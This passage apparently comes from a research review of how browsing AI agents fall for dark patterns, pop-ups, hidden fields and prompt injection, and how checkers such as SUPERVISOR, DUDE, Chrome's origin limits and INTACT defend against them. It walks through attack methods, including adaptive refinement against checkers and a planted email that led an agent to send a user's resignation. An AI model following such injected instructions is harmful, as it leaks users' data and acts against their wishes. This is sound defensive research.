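The gap between agents and people depended heavily on the type of pattern. On the generated sites, claims about what other customers were buying or viewing swayed people in 18% of cases and agents in 60% to 94%. Hidden charges and items added to the basket caught people in 55% of cases and o3 in 50%. An obvious warning in the site's address made little difference to GLM-4.5V, an open model. The patterns worked in 65% of cases when the address described the site as evil and trying to trick the agent, compared with 67% for an ordinary shopping address.

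### A deceived agent or an unstated preference?

These rates include some choices that a user might not mind. If the user asks only for the best-reviewed water bottle and the agent clicks "Accept All" on a cookie pop-up, TrickyArena counts this as a success for the dark pattern, though the agent may have chosen the quickest option on something the user hadn't mentioned. Ersoy and colleagues note that some people are happy to accept certain cookies. Adding a warranty is a clearer case because it spends money the user hadn't agreed to spend.

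DECEPTICON counts an outcome as harmful if it goes against what users would generally want, even if they didn't say so. This standard is reasonable when a shop adds a vase to an order for flowers, but harder to apply when a user asks for "the best" air fryer. In one such task, a pop-up urged the visitor to buy a particular model before it was gone. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed this as marketing and bought a different one. With a larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the message as a sign that the product might be good. The message clearly influenced the agent, but nothing in the request shows that the user got the wrong air fryer.

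Such vague requests may help explain why the studies disagree about claims of popularity or urgency. These claims worked well on the agents in DECEPTICON, but all six agents in Tang and colleagues' tests avoided them. Those agents often took the first or cheapest option without mentioning the claims. A sales message matters little to an agent that is choosing by price, but it can influence the choice when the user has asked for "the best" and the page offers little other information. The studies also differ in size, since Tang and colleagues report a single outcome for each agent and pattern.

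Agents can fall for deceptive designs even when they have been told what the user wants, so an unstated preference doesn't explain every failure. In a small test, Ersoy and colleagues told agents which offer to avoid, often with instructions for refusing it, and the agents still fell for the designs in 43% of runs. An agent can also recognise the trick, know what the user wants, and still answer wrongly. One agent in DECEPTICON was asked whether it opposed not allowing the site to share personal data. It recognised the double negative as deceptive and intended to refuse, but chose "yes", which gave consent.

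### Are more capable agents easier to deceive?

Both benchmarks suggest that more capable models are more susceptible. In DECEPTICON, the patterns worked in 44% of cases on the smallest version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) and in 74% on the largest (72 billion). (The 44% comes from the appendix; the main text gives 38.5%.) But the smallest version completed only 12% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the largest, so it may often have failed before the pattern could work.

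A rough correction leaves out the runs that led nowhere. Let D be the share of runs in which the agent fell for the pattern, and F the share in which it neither fell for the pattern nor completed the task. Among the remaining runs, the share in which the pattern worked is

D / (1 − F)

Cuvin and colleagues give a failure rate for six open models without defining it, but their numbers fit this meaning of F. The table shows the corrected figures for those models and for the TrickyArena agents.

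| Model or agent | Fell for the pattern (D) | Led nowhere (F) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DECEPTICON** | | | |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23% | 65% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 46% | 32% | 68% |
| ERNIE 4.5 VL | 47% | 40% | 78% |
| GLM-4.5V | 65% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 15% | 76% |
| **TrickyArena** | | | |
| Agent-E | 12% | 66% | 36% |
| WebArena | 15% | 67% | 45% |
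| VisualWebArena | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 17% | 83% |
| Skyvern | 72% | 12% | 82% |

In DECEPTICON, the raw rates range from 23% to 65%, but the corrected rates all lie between 67% and 78%, so the weaker models no longer appear resistant. The correction is somewhat unfair to them, though, because it also leaves out runs in which a model resisted the pattern and then failed for another reason.

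Large differences between agents remain in TrickyArena even after the correction, and they come from the harness, since all six agents used the same model. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that Browser Use and Skyvern are good at getting past obstacles and accept whatever lets them continue. The weaker agents may also have completed mainly tasks in which the deceptive pattern was easy to bypass.

Comparing models that can all do the tasks avoids much of this problem. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both completed more than 99% of DECEPTICON's generated tasks when there were no dark patterns. When the patterns were present, GPT-5, the newer and more capable model, fell for them less often than GPT-4o on generated sites (71% against 79%) and about equally often on real ones. Size also stopped making much difference to susceptibility among the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters,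 susceptibility rose by only one percentage point, while task success rose from 23% to 39%. In TrickyArena, Ersoy and colleagues ran three of the agents on different models. These models completed 65% to 69% of tasks without patterns, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for the patterns in 66% of cases and GPT-4o in 51%.

More reasoning can make an agent easier to deceive, at least in one model. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, it completed fewer tasks (27% instead of 38%) but fell for more deceptive patterns (71% instead of 58%). The air fryer example suggests that longer reasoning gave the sales message more chances to influence the choice. The agent is unlikely to have fallen for more patterns because it reached more of them, since it completed fewer tasks. OpenAI's o3, however, fell for between 67% and 70% of patterns whatever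 its reasoning effort.

An agent does seem to need some skill before a deceptive design can work on it. When researchers altered a subscription pop-up in TrickyArena, for example by replacing its button text with pictures of text, DoBrowser accepted the subscription less often but also completed none of the tasks. *Don't Click That* reports a similar result for undefended agents on the RUC benchmark, where Qwen3-VL-4B completed 7% of tasks and clicked decoys in 2%, while UI-TARS completed 44% and clicked decoys in 24%.

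The evidence therefore suggests that agents become more exposed to deceptive designs as they learn to get through a website, but that further gains in capability don't consistently make them easier to deceive. DECEPTICON, published in 2025, includes no 2026 models, and tests of such models on other kinds of decoy have given mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted pasted icons better than smaller models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely accepted false dialogs from an old template, but accepted them on most tasks once they had been refined against it. Newer models may resist familiar tricks but still fall for new ones that a designer has tested on them.

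### Fine print and switches

Agents may also act on text that people skip, such as privacy policies and terms of service. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested this in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), using altered pages from 19 real websites. Before the agent could finish its task, a privacy policy appeared with a malicious command and a plausible reason for collecting sensitive data, such as verifying the user's identity. The attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the command, for example by opening a phishing page and entering information the task didn't require. This is an injection rather than an ordinary dark pattern, and it would normally require a fraudulent or compromised site.

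The attack succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 74% of tasks, on DeepSeek V3 in 72% and on GPT-4o in 67%, although the researchers had told the agents to be privacy-conscious. It succeeded on OpenAI's Operator in only 18%, but Operator completed fewer than half of the tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat all visible text as equally important, whereas people concentrate on prominent elements. In the human test, 38 of 39 participants accepted the malicious policy, and 90% went on to enter sensitive data when prompted. The human and agent rates aren't directly comparable, because the human test counted consent and disclosure rather than obedience to the hidden command.

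Two other tests on the same sites used a switch for a paid membership. When the switch was on by default, the agents left it on in 74% to 100% of tasks. When it was off and emotional language urged the visitor to turn it on, the agents turned it on in at most 3% of tasks, compared with about two thirds of people. Agents may tend to leave a switch as they find it unless the task mentions it, which would explain both results. It is unclear how agents compare with people when the switch is on by default, because the paper's results table gives the human rate as 77% and its text gives it as 36%.

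### What happens when people supervise

Tang and colleagues tested human supervision as a remedy with 22 people and 16 dark patterns. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause, and they could skip a task to signal disagreement. Stopping a task counted as avoiding the pattern.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the deceptive design 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper describes this as an improvement in 14 tasks, but its figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Only about 11 people were tested for each pattern and condition, so small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

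People and agents often failed on the same deceptive designs for different reasons. People relied on habit. Some treated compulsory registration as normal, and others scanned for anything that stood out and missed what was hidden. But when the site added an item to the basket, 70% of people working alone noticed and removed it, whereas some agents saw it and carried on.

People supervising the agent also tended to follow its chosen path and ignore the rest of the page, and they reported noticing dark patterns slightly less often than when working alone. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the interface showed its actions but not its reasons. Many of the gains from supervision came from people stopping a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, rather than from recognising the dark pattern.

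The comparison shows how supervised agents perform against people working alone, but it doesn't show that supervision improved Operator's performance. In the earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. Three of those five had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision: 25% for unnecessary registration, 33% for hidden information and 50% for forced disclosure of personal data. Operator had stopped at the right moment, but most supervisors let the unnecessary registration go ahead.

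## Can an agent be taught to recognise a decoy?

People who supervise an agent let many deceptive designs through, even when the agent has paused to ask, so it would help if the agent could recognise decoys itself. Developers can attempt this in several ways, from adding a sentence to the agent's instructions to using a second model to judge every click.

### Warnings in the prompt

In the 2024 pop-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried two warnings. The short one told the agent to ignore pop-ups, and the longer one also told it to ignore any on-screen instruction to click. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up.

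| Warning | OSWorld, plain screenshots | OSWorld, set-of-mark | VisualWebArena, set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

The longer warning cut the click rate by about a quarter on average across the three tests. Nearly all of that drop came from the desktop tasks, and the click rate on the web tasks hardly changed. The longer warning could also do harm on ordinary pages, where some instructions to click are genuine.

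Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but GPT-4 Turbo with plain screenshots still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. That rose to 44% when the researchers removed the words "Please click" from the pop-up.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't tell pop-ups from the rest of the page. If so, telling an agent to ignore pop-ups wouldn't help. An example in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* fits this explanation. An agent was told in capital letters to ignore all pop-ups, but it described one as a legitimate link and clicked it.

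Some harnesses have built-in warnings. LiteWebAgent's model has instructions to stay within the scope of the task, and SeeAct's has instructions to stop if an action would be harmful. When Wu and colleagues tested five harnesses on pages with deceptive requests, the attacks succeeded in 72% of tasks on LiteWebAgent and 66% on SeeAct. Success rates on the other three ranged from 63% to 71%, so the warnings gave no visible advantage.

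### Worked examples

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, released in March 2025, replaces the warning with examples. Before the agent starts work, the harness adds a few solved cases to its conversation history, each with a screenshot, a task and a sample answer. In the deceptive cases, the answer begins with a section called "Risk/Distraction Analysis", which lists the suspicious elements to ignore, and then plans the next action. In the harmless cases, the analysis notes that nothing is unusual, which should keep the agent from becoming suspicious of everything. The agent then follows the same format on live pages.

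The researchers wrote nine deceptive examples, three for each of three known attacks: Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups, Liao and colleagues' invisible form fields, and distracting advertisements. They tested the defence mainly on GPT-4o. The rates below are per step or per screen, not per task.

| Attack | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups that address the agent | 58.3% | 53.8% | 5.1% |
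| Added form, message in its text | 41.5% | 43.3% | 11.7% |
| Added form, message in a screen-reader label | 42.7% | 45.6% | 17.0% |
| Copy of a real field | 42.7% | 52.6% | 3.5% |
| Distracting advertisements, three sets | 17% to 27% | 6% to 15% | 0% |

The examples did little harm to performance on pages without attacks. Task success rose from 40% to 46% in the pop-up test, and step success fell from 88% to 85% in the form test. The advertisement test had no harmless pages, so its perfect score doesn't measure whether the agent would also reject things it should click. The good results on form fields also include steps where the agent declined to fill in anything.

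With three examples in the same style as the test pop-ups, the agent clicked on a pop-up in 0.3% of steps when it analysed the page before planning, and in 5.7% when it planned first. A language model writes its answer in order, and the later parts depend on the earlier ones. In one failure, the agent chose the pop-up first, then described it as atypical in its analysis but justified the click because the pop-up seemed to fit the task.

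A single example cut the click rate to 2.2%. When the examples showed pop-ups with a different look or a different trick from those in the test, the rate was 6.4%, so the agent had learned something more general than the appearance of one box. But the examples were all of pop-ups, and no attacker was trying to get around them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 all date from 2024.

The researchers left out one set of test pages because they disagreed with its labels. These pages were Google search results whose first entry was always an advertisement, and the dataset counted every click on that advertisement as a mistake. In one case, the user wanted to visit PremiumBeat, a music-licensing site, and the advertisement led there. An agent that had learned to avoid advertisements would have passed over a correct link. A checker therefore needs to know the task as well as the control to judge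 whether the control is a decoy.

### Comparing the page with the task

In their January 2026 paper on deceptive web pages, Wu and colleagues present SUPERVISOR, a check that uses the task. It sits between the model and the browser and examines an action before the harness performs it. It needs no training because it relies on an ordinary language model for its judgements.

SUPERVISOR first extracts facts from the background information given to the agent, such as the address hr@company.com for a job application. If a form would send the application to hrs@company.com, SUPERVISOR detects the mismatch. Wu and colleagues call this environment consistency.

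SUPERVISOR's second check, intention consistency, uses two limits that the system derives from the user's request at the start. One limit covers actions, which are sorted into plain browsing, riskier clicks such as downloads and authorisations, and changes or submissions. The other covers data, from ordinary search terms through personal details to identifiers such as card numbers. At each click, a language model works out what the control does from its attributes and surroundings. SUPERVISOR blocks the action if it exceeds either limit, and gives the reason.

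The researchers tested SUPERVISOR on 500 tasks, such as shopping, job applications and surveys, on pages they had built to contain deceptive requests. Without the defence, the agents carried out the harmful request in 67.5% of cases. SUPERVISOR cut that rate by an average of 78.1%, to about 15%. AGrail, an earlier system that checks each action against a list of safety rules, cut it by 63.9%. A warning in the prompt was the weakest of the five defences tested.

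SUPERVISOR also interfered less with ordinary work than AGrail did. On 500 harmless tasks, the agents completed 81.7% without a defence, 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and 72.4% with AGrail. SUPERVISOR made the tasks take 7.7% longer.

The choice of model inside SUPERVISOR made little difference. Wu and colleagues tried seven models on a sample of 100 tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 17% to 18% of cases whether the checks ran on GPT-5 or on the small open model Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the protection comes from the structure of the checks. The results support this, although all seven models faced the same attacks, none of which was designed to get past SUPERVISOR.

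The test tasks also gave SUPERVISOR unusually helpful background information. In the researchers' main example, SUPERVISOR blocks a pop-up requesting an ID number on a job site because the background specifies that the application requires no sensitive information, a detail few users would think to mention. Wu and colleagues examined 50 attacks that got through and found three causes. When the request was vague, such as "complete the form", SUPERVISOR allowed personal data and accepted a malicious field for it. It also missed contradictions on pages with a lot of text, and it treated "my office address" as ordinary text instead of personal data.

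The protection plan on the mug page could cause the same problem. A request to buy a mug authorises a purchase, so a check on the type of action might allow the plan as part of that purchase. The $15 limit would help only if the checker calculated the new total.

### A second model trained to judge clicks

Zhang, Hua and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ACL in July 2026, trained a model specifically to judge clicks. Their system, DUDE, short for Deceptive UI Detector & Evaluator, adds this second model, the evaluator, to an existing agent. The evaluator receives the screenshot I, the task P and the point C that the agent wants to click. It returns a label and a confidence γ between 0 and 1:

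E(I, P, C) = (label, γ)

The label is −1 for a deceptive click, 0 for an ineffective one and 1 for a legitimate one. The harness performs only clicks labelled 1. If a click gets any other label, the agent drops it and looks for another.

To train the evaluator, the researchers used screenshots on which people had marked the correct element and, where there was one, the decoy. A program generated a click at the centre of each marked area and others at random points elsewhere, so the right label was always known. The evaluator then learned by trial and error from a reward R:

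R = γ if the label is right

R = −α · ω · γ if the label is wrong

The weight ω makes the penalty larger for some mistakes than for others. It is 10 when the evaluator approves a deceptive click, 1 when it blocks a good one, and slightly above 1 when it misjudges an ineffective one. High confidence raises both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of the weight of 10. Suppose a click is either deceptive, with probability q, or good, and set α to 1 and the confidence to the same value for every answer. Approving the click then earns (1 − q) − 10q on average, and calling it deceptive earns q − (1 − q). Approval is better only if q is below 2/13, or about 15%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%, so the weight trains the evaluator to reject some clicks that are probably good.

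The factor α is harder to justify. According to Zhang, Hua and colleagues, it reduces the penalty for clicks near the edge of a marked area, where the right label is less clear. But the formula they print divides by the distance to the edge, which makes the penalty larger there, so either the description or the formula must be wrong.

In a second stage, another model reviews a batch of the evaluator's mistakes and writes guidance, which the researchers add to the evaluator's prompt. They then test the new prompt on those cases and on some that the evaluator had already judged correctly, to check that the guidance hasn't caused new mistakes. Cases that keep failing get priority in later rounds.

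Under the resulting guidance, the evaluator should distrust pre-ticked boxes and not favour the most prominent button. The guidance also includes closing any pop-up as soon as it appears, which would be poor advice when the user needs the pop-up to confirm a delivery address.

### Results on RUC

The screenshots come from RUC (Real UI Clickboxes), a benchmark the researchers built for this purpose. Of its 1,407 samples, 910 show normal pages and 497 contain a decoy. The team collected 200 of the deceptive samples from real websites and generated the other 297 with language models. They cover news, booking, shopping and software sites, and the decoys include pressure tactics, misleading labels, false urgency and overlays that imitate the next step of the task.

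The decoys cover 2.1% of the image on average, while the correct elements cover 0.8%. This reflects real designs, which make the unwanted option prominent. But an evaluator could then score well partly by treating large elements as decoys, and it might miss a small decoy.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues tested DUDE with three agents on 200 tasks. They used two evaluators, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B and the larger UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

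| Agent | Evaluator | Tasks in which it clicked a decoy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | None | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% | 35.5% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% | 33.5% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.5% | 36.5% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.5% | 60.5% |

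With the larger evaluator, the UI-TARS agent made deceptive clicks in 3 tasks instead of 47 and completed 116 tasks instead of 87. The smaller evaluator eliminated deceptive clicks, but its caution reduced the number of completed tasks to 71, which was 16 fewer than the agent completed without an evaluator.

The two weaker agents had low rates of deceptive clicks from the start, but they did very little. GLM-4.6V-Flash clicked neither the correct element nor the decoy in about 86.5% of tasks. In tasks where an agent clicked one or the other, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the decoy 24% of the time, GLM-4.6V-Flash 30% and UI-TARS 35%. Counted this way, the nearly sixfold gap in deceptive clicks between GLM-4.6V-Flash and UI-TARS mostly disappears.

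This also explains a strange result in the paper. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the agent, using either stage of DUDE alone increased deceptive clicks, from 2.0% of tasks to 5.5% with the trained evaluator and 4.5% with the written advice. Using both stages reduced them to zero. Zhang, Hua and colleagues attribute the increases to overconfidence in the first stage and poor visual judgement in the second. A simpler explanation is that the agent was clicking more often. It also completed more tasks in both cases, and the decoy's share of clicks on either the decoy or the correct target fell from 24% to 16% with the evaluator and 23% with the advice.

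Much of the rise in task success has little to do with deception, because the evaluator rejects every click it considers wrong, including clicks on empty space, and the agent tries again. The researchers present this as a second benefit, and on a live site it might be one. But they tested on static screenshots, where a rejected click carries no penalty and the page never changes.

### Gaps in the evidence for DUDE

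The paper sets a limit of three steps per task, yet the agents without DUDE averaged 16 to 29 steps. According to the appendix, a deceptive click counts as ten steps, but this rule can't raise an average above ten. The undefended agents must have worked under a different limit, or the researchers counted steps in a way they don't describe. It is unclear, then, whether the agents with and without DUDE had the same number of attempts. The claim that DUDE cuts total running time from 218 seconds to 48 also depends on these step counts.

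The origin of the 200 test tasks is unclear too. The researchers call them held out, meaning the evaluator hadn't seen them in training, but RUC's test set has only 74 deceptive samples. If all the tasks came from that set, at most 74 contained a decoy, and UI-TARS fell for nearly two thirds of them. If every task contained a decoy, at least 126 came from the training and validation data, and the results would overstate how well DUDE handles new pages.

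Other figures in the paper suggest that the evaluator is less reliable than it appears in the table. In a separate test of the reward, the full version passed only 55.9% of cases and approved deceptive clicks at a rate of 9.75%. Without the weight of 10, that rate was 27.5%, which is good evidence that the weight helps. When the researchers gave the written advice to a closed model without further training, deceptive clicks fell only from 25.0% to 19.4%. This cut of less than a quarter is close to what the longer warning achieved in 2024.

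### False alarms

More than a third of the samples in RUC contain a decoy. An agent doing ordinary work would probably meet far fewer, so a larger share of a checker's alarms would be false. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, of which 10 are aimed at decoys, and a checker catches 95% of those but also stops 5% of good clicks. The checker would stop about 50 good clicks and 9 or 10 bad ones.

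| | Clicks | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at a decoy | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 990 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

The checker raises about 59 alarms, and about 50 of them are false. In general, if r is the share of clicks aimed at decoys, t the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of good clicks that it stops, the share of alarms that are real is

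rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

In the example this is 16%. For half of the alarms to be real, the checker could stop only about 1% of good clicks.

Such a checker cuts deceptive clicks from 10 to an average of 0.5, but it also blocks about 50 good ones. It is therefore worth having only if a deceptive click is more than 5.2 times as bad as a blocked good one. DUDE's ratio of 10 to 1 would favour the checker, but if the two were equally bad, using it would do five times as much harm as having no checker. The ratio should also differ between clicks, since leaking a card number does far more damage than opening an advertisement.

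How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the harness does next. DUDE has the agent try another click, which does little harm unless the evaluator keeps rejecting the right one. Stopping the task is more disruptive. A checker that wrongly stops 5% of good clicks would interrupt about 40% of ten-click tasks, if its errors are independent. Boisvert and colleagues' monitor stopped the task at each alarm, so the agent completed no tasks. Asking the user about each alarm lets the task continue, but a person who has approved 50 harmless clicks may approve the next one without reading it.

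Neither *Don't Click That* nor Wu and colleagues' paper gives the share of good clicks that its checker stopped. The drop of 2.7 percentage points in completed tasks that Wu and colleagues found is the more useful substitute, because they measured it on ordinary tasks without planted attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

A catch rate of 95% applies to the decoys in the test. An attacker who can try designs against the same checker will use one that it misses. If each new design has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker can then show that design to every agent with the same checker, so the 95% rate no longer describes the risk.

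An attacker can succeed far more often by refining dialogs against a specific model. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all dialogs from an old template, but for most tasks, a program that refined dialogs against it found one that worked.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks before real attackers do. The model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the targeted agent's reasoning and actions. It revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the browser agent on the attacks that worked. In one of them, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, although the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

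OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and the company hopes this will keep it ahead of outside attackers. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a model trained this way. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it doesn't show how much the model improved. The adaptive attacks in *SIR* still succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, newer models from other developers that rarely or never fell for a single handwritten injection.

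OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, Fox News reports. OpenAI's training teaches the agent to ignore hostile instructions, which is a narrower aim than recognising decoys in general. An advertisement that reads "Continue to checkout" contains no such instruction, and neither does a box the shop has already ticked.

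Existing safety training shows a similar gap. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agents gave away sensitive data such as card numbers in 56% of cases but granted unnecessary permissions in 81%. Most failed attacks failed because the model refused, and the model refused far more often when faced with an open request for sensitive data than with an "Allow" button.

A separate checker gives the attacker another model to deceive. DUDE's evaluator gets the same screenshot as the agent, and SUPERVISOR reads the page's code around the control, so an attacker could write page text aimed directly at either of them. Neither research team tested this. Wu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, and Zhang, Hua and colleagues designed RUC to represent typical commercial pages rather than the hardest attacks.

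## What does limiting the sites an agent may read and act on prevent?

Unlike a checker that has to recognise decoys, a limit on origins depends only on where a control comes from, not on how convincing it looks. On the mug page, the harness could keep the advertisement from ads.example away from the model without deciding whether "Continue to checkout" is a trick.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

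Google has designed such a limit for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps two sets of origins: read-only origins, where the model may read content, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.

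The planning model reads web pages, so Chrome doesn't let it add origins to the sets by itself. It can propose an origin, but a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gating function never receives page content, so a decoy can't influence it directly. An attacker could still try to get the planning model to propose an origin that sounds relevant.

Chrome runs this check before the planner opens a new origin. Chrome also checks when a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin. Addresses that the model writes are limited to ones that are already public, because a deceived model could otherwise leak private data by putting it in an address and opening the page.

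Keeping two sets reduces the number of ways in which data can leak between sites. Let R be the number of origins the model may read and W the number of those on which it may also act. A deceived agent could carry data from any readable origin to any other origin that is writable, which gives

W × (R − 1)

possible routes. If an agent compares rooms on five hotel sites and may act on all of them, there are 20 routes. If it may act only on the site where it makes the booking, there are four.

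Limiting the sites an agent may act on leaves some routes open, and these matter because the agent has to be allowed to write to some third parties. Iqbal built a checkout page with card fields in a frame from a payment company. The company had added a hidden field and used its placeholder text to ask for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner, asked only to pay, typed them in. The same-origin policy prevents the frame from reading the basket, but an origin limit would still let the agent copy the names into the frame, since it needs both origins to complete the payment.

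### What Chrome has shipped

According to Parker, the first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set, because Google first needed to see how the limits affected users' tasks. This restricts where the agent may act, but if it doesn't also restrict reading, text in an advertiser's frame can still reach the model and influence its actions on the shop's page.

Google launched the agent as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests that winter, Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another origin. This suggests Chrome wasn't yet hiding frames as designed, although the gating function might have classified the test frame as relevant.

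The settings file in Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, has controls on navigation between origins on by default in a copy stored in June 2026. These include a blocklist and a prompt before the agent opens a sensitive site. The setting that confirms navigation to new origins is off. A trial mode is also off in which, according to comments in Chromium's code, the browser queries a server about a new origin but only logs the answer.

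The file also contains an option to remove other sites' frames from the agent's screenshots. The option is part of a screenshot method that is off by default. Google can override these defaults in trials, so the code shows what its engineers have built without establishing which features every user has.

A later Google post, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), says that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but it doesn't mention a separate read-only set. The public evidence therefore suggests that Chrome has some control over where its agent goes, but it doesn't show that Chrome hides unrelated frames from the model.

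### Third-party content under the site's own origin

Even the full design would rely on the browser's record of which site each piece of content belongs to. When another company's script writes an advertisement into the shop's page, the browser treats the advertisement as the shop's own content, so Chrome's check on frames lets it through, as Iqbal points out.

To measure this gap, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026. He compared the browser's attribution with his own record of which script had created or changed each element. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while Iqbal's record attributed 22.7%. On shopping sites, the figures were 8.3% and 22.3%. Across all pages combined, the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site visited.

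Many of the missed elements were controls. The browser missed 92% of the third-party elements that could submit a form, 90% of those that accepted text and 76% of those that could navigate. On 65% of the pages, the browser missed at least one element that could take an agent elsewhere.

The 58.7% total gives more weight to pages with many third-party elements. On the median page with third-party content, the browser missed 46.5%. Iqbal also counts an element as third-party if another company's script only changed it, for example by adding code that responds to a click, so some of these elements were the site's own buttons. He identifies companies by domain, so Sam's Club's separate domain for images counts as a third party. Checkout pages may also differ from landing pages. Still, the browser missed at least one element on 86% of the pages, so the gap is common even if its size depends on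 the definition.

### Planning one element at a time

INTACT, the system in Iqbal's October 2026 preprint, closes much of this gap by recording who made each element. Before a page's own scripts run, INTACT wraps the browser functions that scripts use to create, insert and change elements. When a script calls one of these functions, the wrapper traces the chain of calls back to the script's address and records the company behind it. If INTACT can't identify the script, it treats the element as untrusted.

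INTACT then labels each element with what it can do. For example, a link can navigate, while clicking a paragraph outside any link or button does nothing. These labels come from fixed rules, so an element's wording doesn't affect them.

INTACT divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters so that the model never plans from the whole page. The model chooses the chunk where it can best do the task, then sees that chunk one element at a time. With each element, it gets the user's request and a log of the steps chosen so far, but no text from any other element.

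In one of Iqbal's examples, the task is to search Sam's Club for paper towels. When the model reaches the "Search" button, the log shows that it has already chosen to type into a field of the same form, which is enough for it to choose a click. INTACT's own code then links the click to the button. The model sees no element numbers and returns none, so an attacker would have no number to forge in a false review like the one Choi and colleagues used against Claude in Chrome.

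Before each step runs, the harness checks that the element supports the operation. It also asks the user if a third party created or changed the element. In Iqbal's example, an attacker left a note on a page of insurance quotes, asking AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead of Insurer A's, which the user wanted. A conventional planner followed the note, but INTACT opened only Insurer A's quote because its decision about the note could act only on the note itself, which had nothing to click.

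### How INTACT performed

Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 of the crawled pages, each with one planted attack. He instructed the model, gpt-6-luna, to behave like a compromised agent and follow injected instructions. The test therefore measures the effects a deceived model can cause, not how often a model is deceived. The conventional planner in the comparison used the same model but read the whole page at once.

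In this test, an outbound attack was a request for the agent to click someone else's element, and an inbound attack was a request for it to type data from the page into the attacker's own field. The rates combine attacks aimed at the site with those aimed at another third party.

| Attack | Where the attacker's content sat | Conventional planner followed it | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
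| Outbound | In the site's own document | 72% | 1% |
| Outbound | In a frame from another origin | 76% | 2% |
| Inbound | In the site's own document | 79% | 44% |
| Inbound | In a frame from another origin | 65% | 5% |
| All attacks | | 73.1% | 12.8% |

The two overall rates measure different harms. An attack that the conventional planner followed would have gone ahead, while one that got through INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The conventional planner also copied the requested data into the attacker's field in 63% of inbound attacks, while INTACT never did, because the model couldn't see the field and the data together.

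The 44% is the most relevant figure for decoys. In all 119 of those cases, INTACT's planner chose to click a "Continue" button that the attacker had placed with the field. Such clicks account for 85% of the attacks that got through. Isolation stops one element's text from influencing clicks on another, but a look-alike button can attract a click without any other text. Isolation may even make the decoy harder to recognise, because the model can't compare it with the real button. INTACT would still ask the user before clicking it, so the protection depends on the user's answer, which Iqbal did not test.

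INTACT would also ask for consent in 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks. About half of these requests would concern cookie and consent dialogs from other companies. If one task in 100 encountered an attack like those in the test, only about 1% of the requests would involve an attack, so users might get used to approving requests.

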